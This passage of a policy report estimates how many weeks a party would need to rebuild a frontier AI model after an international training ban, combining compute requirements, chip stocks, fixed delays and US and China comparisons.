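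A company developing a frontier model for the first time may thus need 10 or more times the computation of the final run. A developer repeating its own work needs less. Epoch AI similarly argues that if most of the spending goes on exploration, competitors who learn what works can get the same result for a fraction of the cost, and a former developer with complete records knows much more than a competitor.

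Such a team could skip the experiments whose only purpose was to make a choice:

- Comparisons between model designs, because it knows which one it used.
- Small training runs to find the best settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step.
- Tests of different mixtures of training data, if it has kept the final mixture.
- Ideas that failed, and models that the company trained and then abandoned.

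The team would also have to check that its old code still runs correctly, especially if the available chips differ from those it used before. It would probably do a few smaller runs before committing a whole campus to a large one. It might have to repeat part of the final run after a fault, and reinforcement learning could go wrong in new ways even with the same recipe. If some of the artificial data were missing, the team would have to regenerate it, perhaps with a weaker model.

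To include this work, we can multiply the final run by a number between 1 and 10:

Computation for the rebuild = final training run × development multiplier

A multiplier of 1 means that the old recipe works the first time and the team needs only the final run. A multiplier of 10 means that the team gains little from its records and must repeat a full development programme at the low end of OpenAI's ratio. The middle value, 5, applies if the original development took 10 times the computation of the final run and the team can skip half of it, or if it took 25 times and the team can skip four-fifths. No published study has measured how much a team would save when repeating its own work, so 5 is a judgement. For a party with only open-weight models and no records, the multiplier should be closer to 10, or higher.

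| | Final run (FLOP) | Multiplier | Computation for the rebuild (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^26 | 5 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| High | 10^27 | 10 | 10^28 |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires both the final run and the multiplier to be at the same end of their ranges. The two inputs also affect the schedule differently, because the team can divide its experiments among many sites, but the final run probably has to stay on one campus, and there are practical limits on how long it can last.

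### Could AI choose the experiments?

AI could reduce the experimental work further by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, which separated research judgement from programming skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

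The middle multiplier stays at 5 because in the standard case the party has destroyed Opus 5.5 along with its other frontier models. Open-weight models are about six to eight months behind. If they trail by the same amount at choosing experiments, and efficiency doubles every three months, they would be four to six times less efficient than Opus 5.5, and therefore worse than the best human experts. If Opus 5.5 were still available and its 2.3-fold advantage applied to all the experiments in a rebuild, the multiplier would fall to about 2.7 (1 for the final run, plus 4 ÷ 2.3).

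A party that had kept a model like Opus 5.5 for commercial use would benefit more, although choosing experiments is only part of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on another test, InnovationEval, that AI cannot yet automate all of AI research. An agreement that bans new models but allows strong existing ones to stay in service would still leave each party with a capable research assistant.

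### Better algorithms lower the requirement

The figures so far assume the methods of late 2026. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, through better model designs, better data and better post-training. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, then:

Requirement after t years = requirement today ÷ (annual factor)^t

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a factor of three, but progress in 2026 may have been faster. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all need it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of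 Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates frontier models, who likewise called gains in computing efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so the computation needed for a frontier model did not necessarily fall that much faster, and METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores. Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods, available from 2026, are worth about a threefold increase in computation. Together with gains in post-training, they could make the requirement fall more than threefold a year.

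Little of the gain seems to come from running chips closer to their peak speed. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes an estimate that improvements in software and hardware use had made training up to 20 times more efficient. In large training runs with published figures, utilisation varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Engineers found improvements, but these were largely cancelled out because larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips.

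The table applies three annual factors to the middle value for the final run. A factor of 3 per year is the historical trend. The other two are assumptions, one for a world in which a ban slows research and one for a further acceleration.

| Annual factor | Today (FLOP) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
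| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 |

These requirements are for the capability level of late 2026. Later frontier models could still need more computation, because developers use larger budgets along with better methods. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

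Under an agreement, the same number of chips becomes more dangerous as computing requirements fall. backslashN worries that this has already undermined Plan A, which would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods cut that by a factor of three, rebuilding it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Using 16-bit arithmetic, 1,600 H100s would need about four years to do this, even at 50 percent utilisation. A secret project would need a much larger cluster to finish in months.

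### Whether a research ban would slow the decline

The 2025 draft agreement would ban research that makes training more efficient. A training limit alone might also slow such research, because the benefits of some methods only become clear in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers limited to small runs could easily discard it. They could also adopt a method that works well in small runs but fails in large ones, and they would not find out until the agreement ended.

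This also affects the multiplier. A party knows how its old recipe behaves at full scale, but before using methods discovered during the agreement, it would have to test them in larger runs. Those tests would use part of the computation that the new methods save in the final run.

A ban would be hard to enforce on theoretical work and small laboratories, which need few chips. Companies would also keep looking for more efficient ways to serve their existing models, and some of those methods would help with training. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the computation that companies use to improve AI capabilities. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that use little computation as negligible,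 which makes the rule easier to apply but would leave theoretical work and small experiments largely unrestricted.

A ban would therefore most plausibly slow the decline, though nobody has measured by how much. An annual factor of 1.5 is a reasonable assumption for a ban that works fairly well. If the ban failed and research continued in secret, the party doing the research could rebuild frontier AI much faster than its rivals realised.

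### The case for publishing training computation

Much of the uncertainty about how much computation the final training run uses exists only because developers do not publish the figure, which they already have. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they should publish it for every model. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more openness. A company could publish its training figures right away, while some other forms of openness, such as a public system for reporting security incidents, take time to set up.

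Another reason is that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for identifying frontier models, according to 机器之心. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, the public cannot use the threshold to tell which models are the most capable. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

Developers have some reason to keep training figures secret, because competitors can use them to judge how efficient a company's methods are, particularly if they can compare them with the model's test scores. Pachocki acknowledged a similar drawback when publishing OpenAI's loss figures but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. Kaplan objects that training computation has become a poor guide to capability. That is a good argument against using it as the only limit, but estimating reconstitution time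 still requires the figure, because that time depends on how much computation a known level of capability takes.

A single total for each model would still leave out the experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how they allocate their computing, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. To be useful for estimating a rebuild, a disclosure would have to state the number format, separate pretraining from post-training, include the computation used by any larger model that supplied training data, and give the total for experiments and failed runs. If even two or three developers published these figures, the development multiplier could be measured instead of estimated by judgement.

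## Delays that more chips do not shorten

Fixed delay is the time in a rebuild that additional chips do not shorten, such as the time engineers need to relearn a forgotten method. It is added to the computing time, which more chips do shorten, so it could make up most of the reconstitution time for a party with plenty of chips. It includes switching sites to training, some of the waiting during reinforcement learning, reassembling teams and testing the finished model. Nobody has measured these delays for a real rebuild, so the estimates below rely on related cases and on judgement.

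### Switching a site to training

In a rebuild, the buildings, power supply and chips are already in place. The operator still has to end its customers' work or move it elsewhere, check the links between racks and replace any that are too slow, test the whole cluster, and load the training code and data.

Installation times for new hardware are a useful comparison, though they include work that a rebuild would not need. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware first earned income about three months after delivery. Epoch AI notes that by late 2025 this was happening "within weeks". Such a quick improvement suggests that better organisation could have avoided much of the original delay.

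The fastest documented build is the first Colossus site, built for xAI (now SpaceXAI). NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and the network, reports that the two companies built the facility in 122 days, while sites of that size typically take many months or years. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. A site with its racks already connected could be ready sooner. However, xAI may have started training on only part of the cluster, and NVIDIA had a commercial reason to publicise an unusually fast project.

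A rebuild also avoids construction delays like the one that made CoreWeave lower its revenue forecast in November 2025, when an outside developer was late finishing a data centre (Fortune, 2025).

Moving the training data takes little time. The 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B take up about 62 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 14 hours. Images and video need more space, but large sites usually have faster connections.

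Ending customer work could take longer. SpaceX rented the whole Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, but both companies had agreed to the change. In a rebuild, a company acting alone might have to give its customers notice or compensate them. A government could order the change immediately, though hospitals and banks would still need time to move essential services to other chips.

Whether the operator would need new network equipment is the most uncertain part. A campus that trained frontier models before the agreement probably still has fast links between its racks, but the 2025 draft agreement would let inspectors limit the speed of those links. If the operator had to remove equipment to comply, it might need months to obtain and install enough switches and cables for thousands of racks. The operator could reverse a software limit much faster.

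The party could start a training run on the first part of the campus to become free and expand it as the operator cleared the rest. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips to a run already under way, with some engineering effort.

### The minimum time for a training run

Training is a sequence of updates to the model's weights, each based on a batch of text. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so many chips can share the work of one batch, but they cannot do all the updates at once.

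A developer can reduce the number of updates by making each batch larger. This helps because a small batch gives only a rough indication of how the weights should change. Once the indication is accurate enough, more text adds little. The batch size at which the benefit starts to fall off quickly is the critical batch size. Researchers at OpenAI proposed an approximate formula in 2018:

Progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

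An update makes half the maximum possible progress at the critical batch size, and 91 percent with a batch ten times larger. The larger batch reduces the number of updates needed by 45 percent, but the developer must process 5.5 times as much text, so most of the additional computation is wasted.

Each update also takes a minimum time, called the latency limit, because the calculation has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, considered a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, which makes 400 in sequence. They could run one multiplication in about 4.5 microseconds at best on an Nvidia A100 chip, and they allowed 9 microseconds for each to include communication between chips. An update to this model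 therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer has.

Adding chips lowers efficiency well before that limit, because each chip gets a smaller share of the work and spends more of its time moving data. For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that efficiency starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that a run above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP can't be finished in that time at any efficiency. They caution that these figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

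In their formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed. Working backwards from the three-month figures gives the minimum time for a smaller run:

Minimum time = 3 months × √(size of the run ÷ largest three-month run)

The table applies this to the range of final training runs estimated for the standard case.

| Final training run (FLOP) | Shortest efficient run | Latency limit |
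|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 6 days | 5 hours |
| 3 × 10^26 | 11 days | 8 hours |
| 10^27 | 20 days | 15 hours |

More chips would still make a run shorter than the middle column's figures, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would make the run 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. Once a run reaches the latency limit, more chips would not shorten it further.

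These times are optimistic in some ways. The formulas assume that chips never fail and run close to full speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the same number of chips would take two and a half times as long, or about four weeks instead of 11 days. The formulas also assume about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used 400 per active parameter. A model trained at that ratio with the same total computation would need about 4.5 times as many updates.

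Later research on batch size points the other way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed batches of about 4 million tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text, and cites an earlier estimate:

Critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives a batch size of 36 million tokens, nine times the 2024 assumption, so the run would need about a ninth as many updates. But the estimate comes from a model with 302 million parameters and may not hold for one more than a thousand times larger. Researchers at DeepSeek had reported that batch sizes could grow even faster with the size of the run. Their formula raises the point at which a three-month run loses efficiency from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

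*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 theory no longer fits current training methods. It finds that the most efficient batch size rises as the model improves, and proposes increasing the batch size during the run.

For the middle estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, one to four weeks is a reasonable minimum computing time for the first phase of training. This minimum matters only to a party whose chips could otherwise finish sooner, and it should not be added to the fixed delay.

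### Why observed runs last longer

Real training runs last much longer than these minimums. The H100-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B come to about 80 days on 16,000 chips. The same formulas give a shortest efficient time of less than a week for a run of that size, or about two weeks at the utilisation Meta achieved, so Meta could probably have finished much sooner with more chips.

Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs become about five times as long in five years. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

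Epoch AI also estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not pay, because a developer that starts early is committed to older methods and chips. A competitor that starts later and finishes on the same day may get a better model from a shorter run. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, and that the computation a dollar buys grows by 1.35 times. Together these make each month of training about 4.05 times as productive after a year. For a run of t years with a fixed finishing date:

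Value of the run ∝ t ÷ 4.05^t

The value is highest at t = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The peak is fairly flat, since a run of 6 or 12 months achieves about 94 percent of the maximum. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

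The observed lengths of training runs therefore depend on choices as well as technical limits. A developer in normal competition has to divide its chips among experiments, customers and several models, and using fewer chips for longer may suit its budget and release schedule. A party racing to rebuild a known model would have good reason to put more chips on the final training run.

The nine-month argument also changes when the target is fixed. If a party's chips stay the same while methods improve threefold a year, starting later lets it finish sooner only if the run would otherwise take more than about 11 months (1 ÷ ln 3 years). For a shorter run, the party finishes soonest by starting immediately.

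### Waiting for long tasks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own minimum time, because the developer can update the weights only after the model has finished some attempts and a program or another model has scored them. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up a single attempt, because the model writes tokens one at a time. If the task involves running software or a scientific simulation, the model also has to wait for the result.

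On the hardware described earlier, reading the weights of Kimi K2.6 once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If a model of that size needs one reading per token, an attempt of 200,000 tokens takes at least about three minutes. At a more typical 50 tokens a second, it takes more than an hour.

Suppose training needs 500 updates, and each update has to wait for the slowest attempt. The waiting adds up to about three and a half days if the slowest attempt takes 10 minutes, three weeks if it takes an hour, and 12 weeks if it takes four hours. The 500 updates are only an illustration, but this is why training on long tasks can be slow even with unlimited chips.

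Developers can avoid some of the waiting by updating the model with the attempts that have finished while the longer ones continue. The late results then come from an older version of the model, and they become less useful the more the model has changed. Developers can also set a time limit on attempts, but the model may then perform worse on long tasks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came 59 days after GLM-5.2, which gives a rough sense of how long these delays last. Some of that time went to computation that more chips could have shortened, so the delays themselves took less than 59 days, unless Z.ai began work on GLM-5.3 before GLM-5.2 came out. They would plausibly take one to four weeks for a group that already has its training problems and scoring programs. A group without them would have to rebuild them first.

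### Teams and unwritten knowledge

In the standard case, a party has kept its staff, but they may have spent years on other work. A company under a training limit would need fewer people who can run large training jobs, and some would leave. The code and records would preserve the training recipe, but they might not show which warning signs during a run are serious or why an engineer changed a setting.

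Experienced staff are scarce even when training is legal. In 2025, Meta had money, chips and several generations of its own models, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still recruited top researchers personally and offered them very large pay packages. A party rebuilding in a hurry would have to compete for the same people, although a government could recall former staff or move people between companies.

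An outside group took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which gives some idea of how long rebuilding a model can take without the original team. A frontier language model is a much larger engineering project, but a team with complete records would start with far more information than that group had.

Much of the preparation can take place while operators clear the data centres, so it may add nothing to the total if the old team is still together. A team that has not trained a large model for several years might add a month, mostly through mistakes in its first trial runs. If the staff have dispersed, preparation alone could exceed all the other fixed delays. The delay therefore depends partly on how long the agreement lasts, since people forget, retire and change careers.

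### Testing the finished model

Reconstitution ends when tests show that the model has reached the target level, so at least some testing is part of the delay. More chips speed up standard test questions, because a developer can run thousands of them at once. Long tasks take more time, as they do in training, and people have to examine unexpected results. If the model falls short, the team has to decide whether to repair it with more post-training or go back to an earlier stage.

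Safety testing before wide use can take longer. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, which gives a rough guide, although some of that time probably went to commercial preparation. A government that needed the model urgently might also accept shorter testing and a greater risk that the model would fail or behave dangerously in use.

A reasonable allowance is one week for a quick confirmation of the model's level, two weeks for ordinary testing with some repairs, and six weeks for a cautious review. Confirmation by the other parties to an agreement could take longer, but it would not delay when the owner could use the model.

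### Whether AI could shorten the human work

If an agreement left existing AI systems in service, a party could use them for work that people would otherwise do in a rebuild, such as repairing old code, watching the training run for faults and analysing test results. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

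METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Human work may have sped up more than overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that growth in training computation provides part of the progress, so software research must have accelerated by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experimental computation matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as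 much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, describes the estimate as very uncertain.

These figures are hard to apply to a rebuild. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other developers' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

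Even a large speedup from AI would have a limited effect on the total delay. Suppose the fixed delay is eight weeks and half of it is work that AI can speed up. Doubling the speed of that half would reduce the total to six weeks, and a tenfold speedup would reduce it to about four and a half. The other four weeks consist of physical work, customers' notice periods and waiting for long tasks to finish.

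In the standard case, the party would have only open-weight models to help it, but using them could still save a week or two. The estimates below do not subtract this time, because METR measured research progress, and nobody has measured how much AI speeds up restarting a data centre or an old training programme.

### Estimates of 4, 8 and 26 weeks

The values below are assumptions for the standard case. They include only time that adds to the total, so preparation that a team can finish while the sites are being cleared is listed as zero.

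| Part of the fixed delay | Low (weeks) | Middle (weeks) | High (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching sites | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Waiting in reinforcement learning | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Teams and know-how | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Testing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 26 |

The low total of four weeks assumes a former training campus with its network intact, a team that is still together and a recipe that works the first time. Switching takes slightly less than the 19 days it took at Colossus because the racks are already in place. A government or company could probably achieve this total only if it prepared before the decision to resume.

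The middle total of eight weeks assumes that switching takes about as long as it did for Colossus, and adds time to retrain some staff and make a few repairs to the model. Switching existing chips could take longer than that because Colossus was an exceptional project, or less time because xAI had to install new hardware there. These differences may roughly cancel out.

The high total of 26 weeks uses CoreWeave's earlier installation time of about three months, which a party might need if it had to replace much of the network. It also assumes that the team is out of practice, that reinforcement learning depends on long tasks and that testing is cautious. All of these conditions could hold after a long agreement, but a determined party could overlap some of the work and finish sooner. A party whose teams have dispersed could need considerably longer than 26 weeks.

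## Calculating the weeks

Reconstitution time is the fixed delay plus the computing time:

Weeks = fixed delay + (final run × development multiplier) ÷ (installed stock × reallocatable share × FLOP per chip per week)

The number of weeks a rebuild takes is the computation a party needs divided by the computation its chips can do in a week. No published study combines these inputs, so the estimates here are new. They rest partly on assumptions, and nobody has tested them against a real rebuild.

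The first calculation, the reference case, uses these values:

| Input | Value | Where the report explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | 16 million H100e | How many AI chips the world has installed |
| Reallocatable share | 25 percent | How much of the stock could be moved to training |
| Final training run | 10^27 FLOP | How much computation a frontier model needs |
| Development multiplier | 5 | How much computation a frontier model needs |
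| Fixed delay | 8 weeks | Delays that more chips do not shorten |

Two of these values give a longer computing time than the middle estimates for late 2026 would. The 16 million H100e is the number working at the end of 2025 and is based on sales data, while the 35 million for the end of 2026 is an extrapolation. The run of 10^27 FLOP is the top of the estimated range and roughly the reported size of GPT-6 Astra. The middle estimates follow later for comparison.

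Some evidence also supports the larger run. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven points above the earlier extrapolation of 167 for late 2026. At 14 points a year, that is half a year of extra progress. Anthropic has not published how much computation the model took.

### Weekly output of a million chips

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 989 trillion in 16-bit. A week has 604,800 seconds, so at 30 percent utilisation one chip performs:

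1.98 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 604,800 = 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP per week

A million H100e perform 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP a week, enough for about 17 training runs the size of GPT-4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 30 percent is the only input that the earlier sections did not settle. Published figures fall on both sides of it once they are all expressed as a share of peak 8-bit speed:

| Run or test | Number format | Share of peak 8-bit speed |
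|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,000 H100s | 16-bit | 19 to 22 percent |
| DeepSeek and Llama 4 models | 8-bit | About 20 percent |
| NVIDIA test, 64 H100s | 8-bit | 37 percent |
| NVIDIA test, 64 GB200 chips | 8-bit | 40 percent |
| NVIDIA test, 64 GB300 chips | 8-bit | 48 percent |

The second row comes from *The yield rate of large training clusters*, a company blog post. It gives 40 percent as typical but only 20 percent for 8-bit training of models that use just some of their parameters for each token, as most leading open-weight models do.

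The last three rows come from NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, which lists 736 trillion operations per second for each H100. The two newer chips reached 1,956 and 2,353 trillion, and each counts as 2.5 H100e in the percentages. NVIDIA ran these short tests on 64 chips. A run on a whole campus loses more time to faults and to communication between distant racks.

Utilization of 30 percent is higher than the large published runs achieved and lower than the small tests achieved. This estimate assumes that developers have learned to use 8-bit arithmetic better since 2025 and that newer chips help. Reinforcement learning could lower the average, because memory speed often limits a model while it writes its attempts. A range of 20 to 45 percent seems reasonable. At 20 percent, a million H100e perform 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP a week, and every computing time is 50 percent longer.

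A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic should use the lower figure, which is about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B.

### The reference case

The calculation has four steps:

1. The rebuild needs 10^27 × 5 = 5 × 10^27 FLOP.
2. The party moves 16 million × 0.25 = 4 million H100e to training.
3. Those chips perform 4 × 3.6 × 10^26 = 1.44 × 10^27 FLOP a week.
4. Computing takes 5 ÷ 1.44 = 3.5 weeks, and the 8-week delay brings the total to 11.5 weeks.

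This estimate treats the whole world as one party, so any single country with the same inputs would take at least as long. For other numbers of chips, the computing time in weeks is 13.9 divided by the number of H100e moved, in millions.

The newest figure for the world total has to be calculated from a partial count. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, with computing power equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of about 44 million H100e.

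The figure of 44 million is probably too high for chips in operation at that date. If total sales had grown from 20 million H100e at 2.5 times a year, they would have reached 34 million by the end of July. In May, Epoch AI thought growth of three times a year was likely, which would give 38 million. Liang's description also covers sites still under construction, so some of the 12 million may not have been running. Still, 44 million is within the range of 23 to 53 million for the end of the year.

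On the other hand, fewer chips may have been working at the end of 2025 than estimated. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would lengthen the gap between sale and use. If that gap was two quarters, only 12 million H100e were working.

| Working stock (million H100e) | Basis | Computing, run of 10^27 (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Computing, run of 3 × 10^26 (weeks) |
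|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | End of 2025, two-quarter delay | 4.6 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | End of 2025, one-quarter delay | 3.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| 35 | End of 2026, extrapolated | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| 44 | July 2026, implied by Liang | 1.3 | 9.3 | 0.4 |

Although the largest stock is almost four times the smallest, the total changes by only about three weeks. The size of the run can matter more. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so a run one year later on that trend would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. With 16 million H100e installed, the computing time for that run would be 8.7 weeks and the total almost 17 weeks.

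### What the division leaves out

The formula assumes that every chip the party moves can work on every part of the job. In practice, the final run probably has to stay on one campus, while experiments can use all the sites. Suppose the party in the reference case first runs its experiments on all 4 million H100e, then trains the final model at a site the size of Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million. The experiments take 2.8 weeks and the final run takes 2.5, so computing takes 5.3 weeks instead of 3.5.

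The formula also sets no minimum time. With 35 million H100e installed and the middle estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the final run, it gives about three days of computing. But the first phase of such a run takes at least one to four weeks however many chips are used, so this minimum should replace any shorter result.

With the middle estimates for late 2026, the total is therefore about 9 to 12 weeks instead of 8.5. The reference case gives a similar total for a different reason, since it has fewer chips and a larger run.

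### When the delay becomes the larger part

The computing time equals the 8-week delay when a party moves about 1.7 million H100e to training (13.9 ÷ 8). A country with 7 million H100e installed could do this by moving 25 percent of them. With more chips than that, the delay is longer than the computing time, and even an unlimited number of additional chips would save less than 8 weeks.

| Chips moved (million H100e) | Computing (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Weeks saved by doubling the chips |
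|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35 | 43 | 17 |
| 1 | 14 | 22 | 7 |
| 1.7 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| 8.75 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

The crossover also depends on the size of the final run and the length of the delay. For a final run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it is about 520,000 H100e, less than half the size of Colossus 2. For the larger run, it is about 540,000 H100e with a 26-week delay, and would rise to 3.5 million if a well-prepared party cut the delay to four weeks.

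Once a party has moved more chips than the crossover of 1.7 million, halving the 8-week delay saves it four weeks, which is more than it would save by doubling its chips. It could shorten the delay by, for example, keeping its training teams together or leaving the fast links between racks in place. Inspectors who only count chips would miss these preparations. Some agreed limits would lengthen the delay and others would lengthen the computing time, as calculated in *How agreed limits change the estimate*.

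### The United States and China

The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent. If both countries move a quarter of their chips and all the other inputs stay the same, the reference case gives:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working stock (million H100e) | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Moved to training (million H100e) | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Computing (weeks) | 5 | 35 |
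| Fixed delay (weeks) | 8 | 8 |
| Total (weeks) | 13 | 43 |

China's computing time is 7.2 times as long as that of the United States, but its total time is only about 3.3 times as long because both countries have the same delay. The United States is above the crossover and China is far below it. Doubling each country's chips would save China 17 weeks and the United States about two and a half weeks.

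The Chinese share depends heavily on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Adding the estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips to the 1.16 million in Epoch AI's count of Chinese companies' chips gives 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Smuggling therefore largely explains why that count is so far below a 10 percent share. The low end of the smuggling range gives a 7 percent share and a computing time of 48 weeks, and the high end gives 14 percent and 25 weeks. Smuggled chips may be scattered among many owners, which would make them harder to gather for one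 project.

China's smaller sites could add more time. If China ran the experiments on all 400,000 H100e and then trained the final model at a single site with 130,000, the computing would take 49 weeks instead of 35. Linking several sites would save some of those 14 extra weeks.

However, if China raised the share of chips it moved to 60 percent, its computing time would fall to 14.5 weeks and its total to about 22. The same change would save the United States only about three weeks. A Chinese government willing to disrupt its own AI services could therefore close much of the gap, and no one could foresee this from chip counts alone.

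The gap between China and the United States is also smaller with later figures. By the end of 2026, China may have 2 to 3.5 million H100e working and the United States 25 million. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, China would need 16 to 28 weeks of computing and the United States about two. For a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, China would need 5 to 8 weeks, and the United States would need only the minimum of one to four weeks. China would then be a few weeks behind, compared with 30 weeks in the reference case. Whether the gap is months or weeks depends mainly on how much computation the target model takes.

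### Low, middle and high cases

The next table applies the formula to the low, middle and high estimates for the whole world. The low case combines all the values that shorten the rebuild, and the high case combines all those that lengthen it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working stock (million H100e) | 53 | 35 | 23 |
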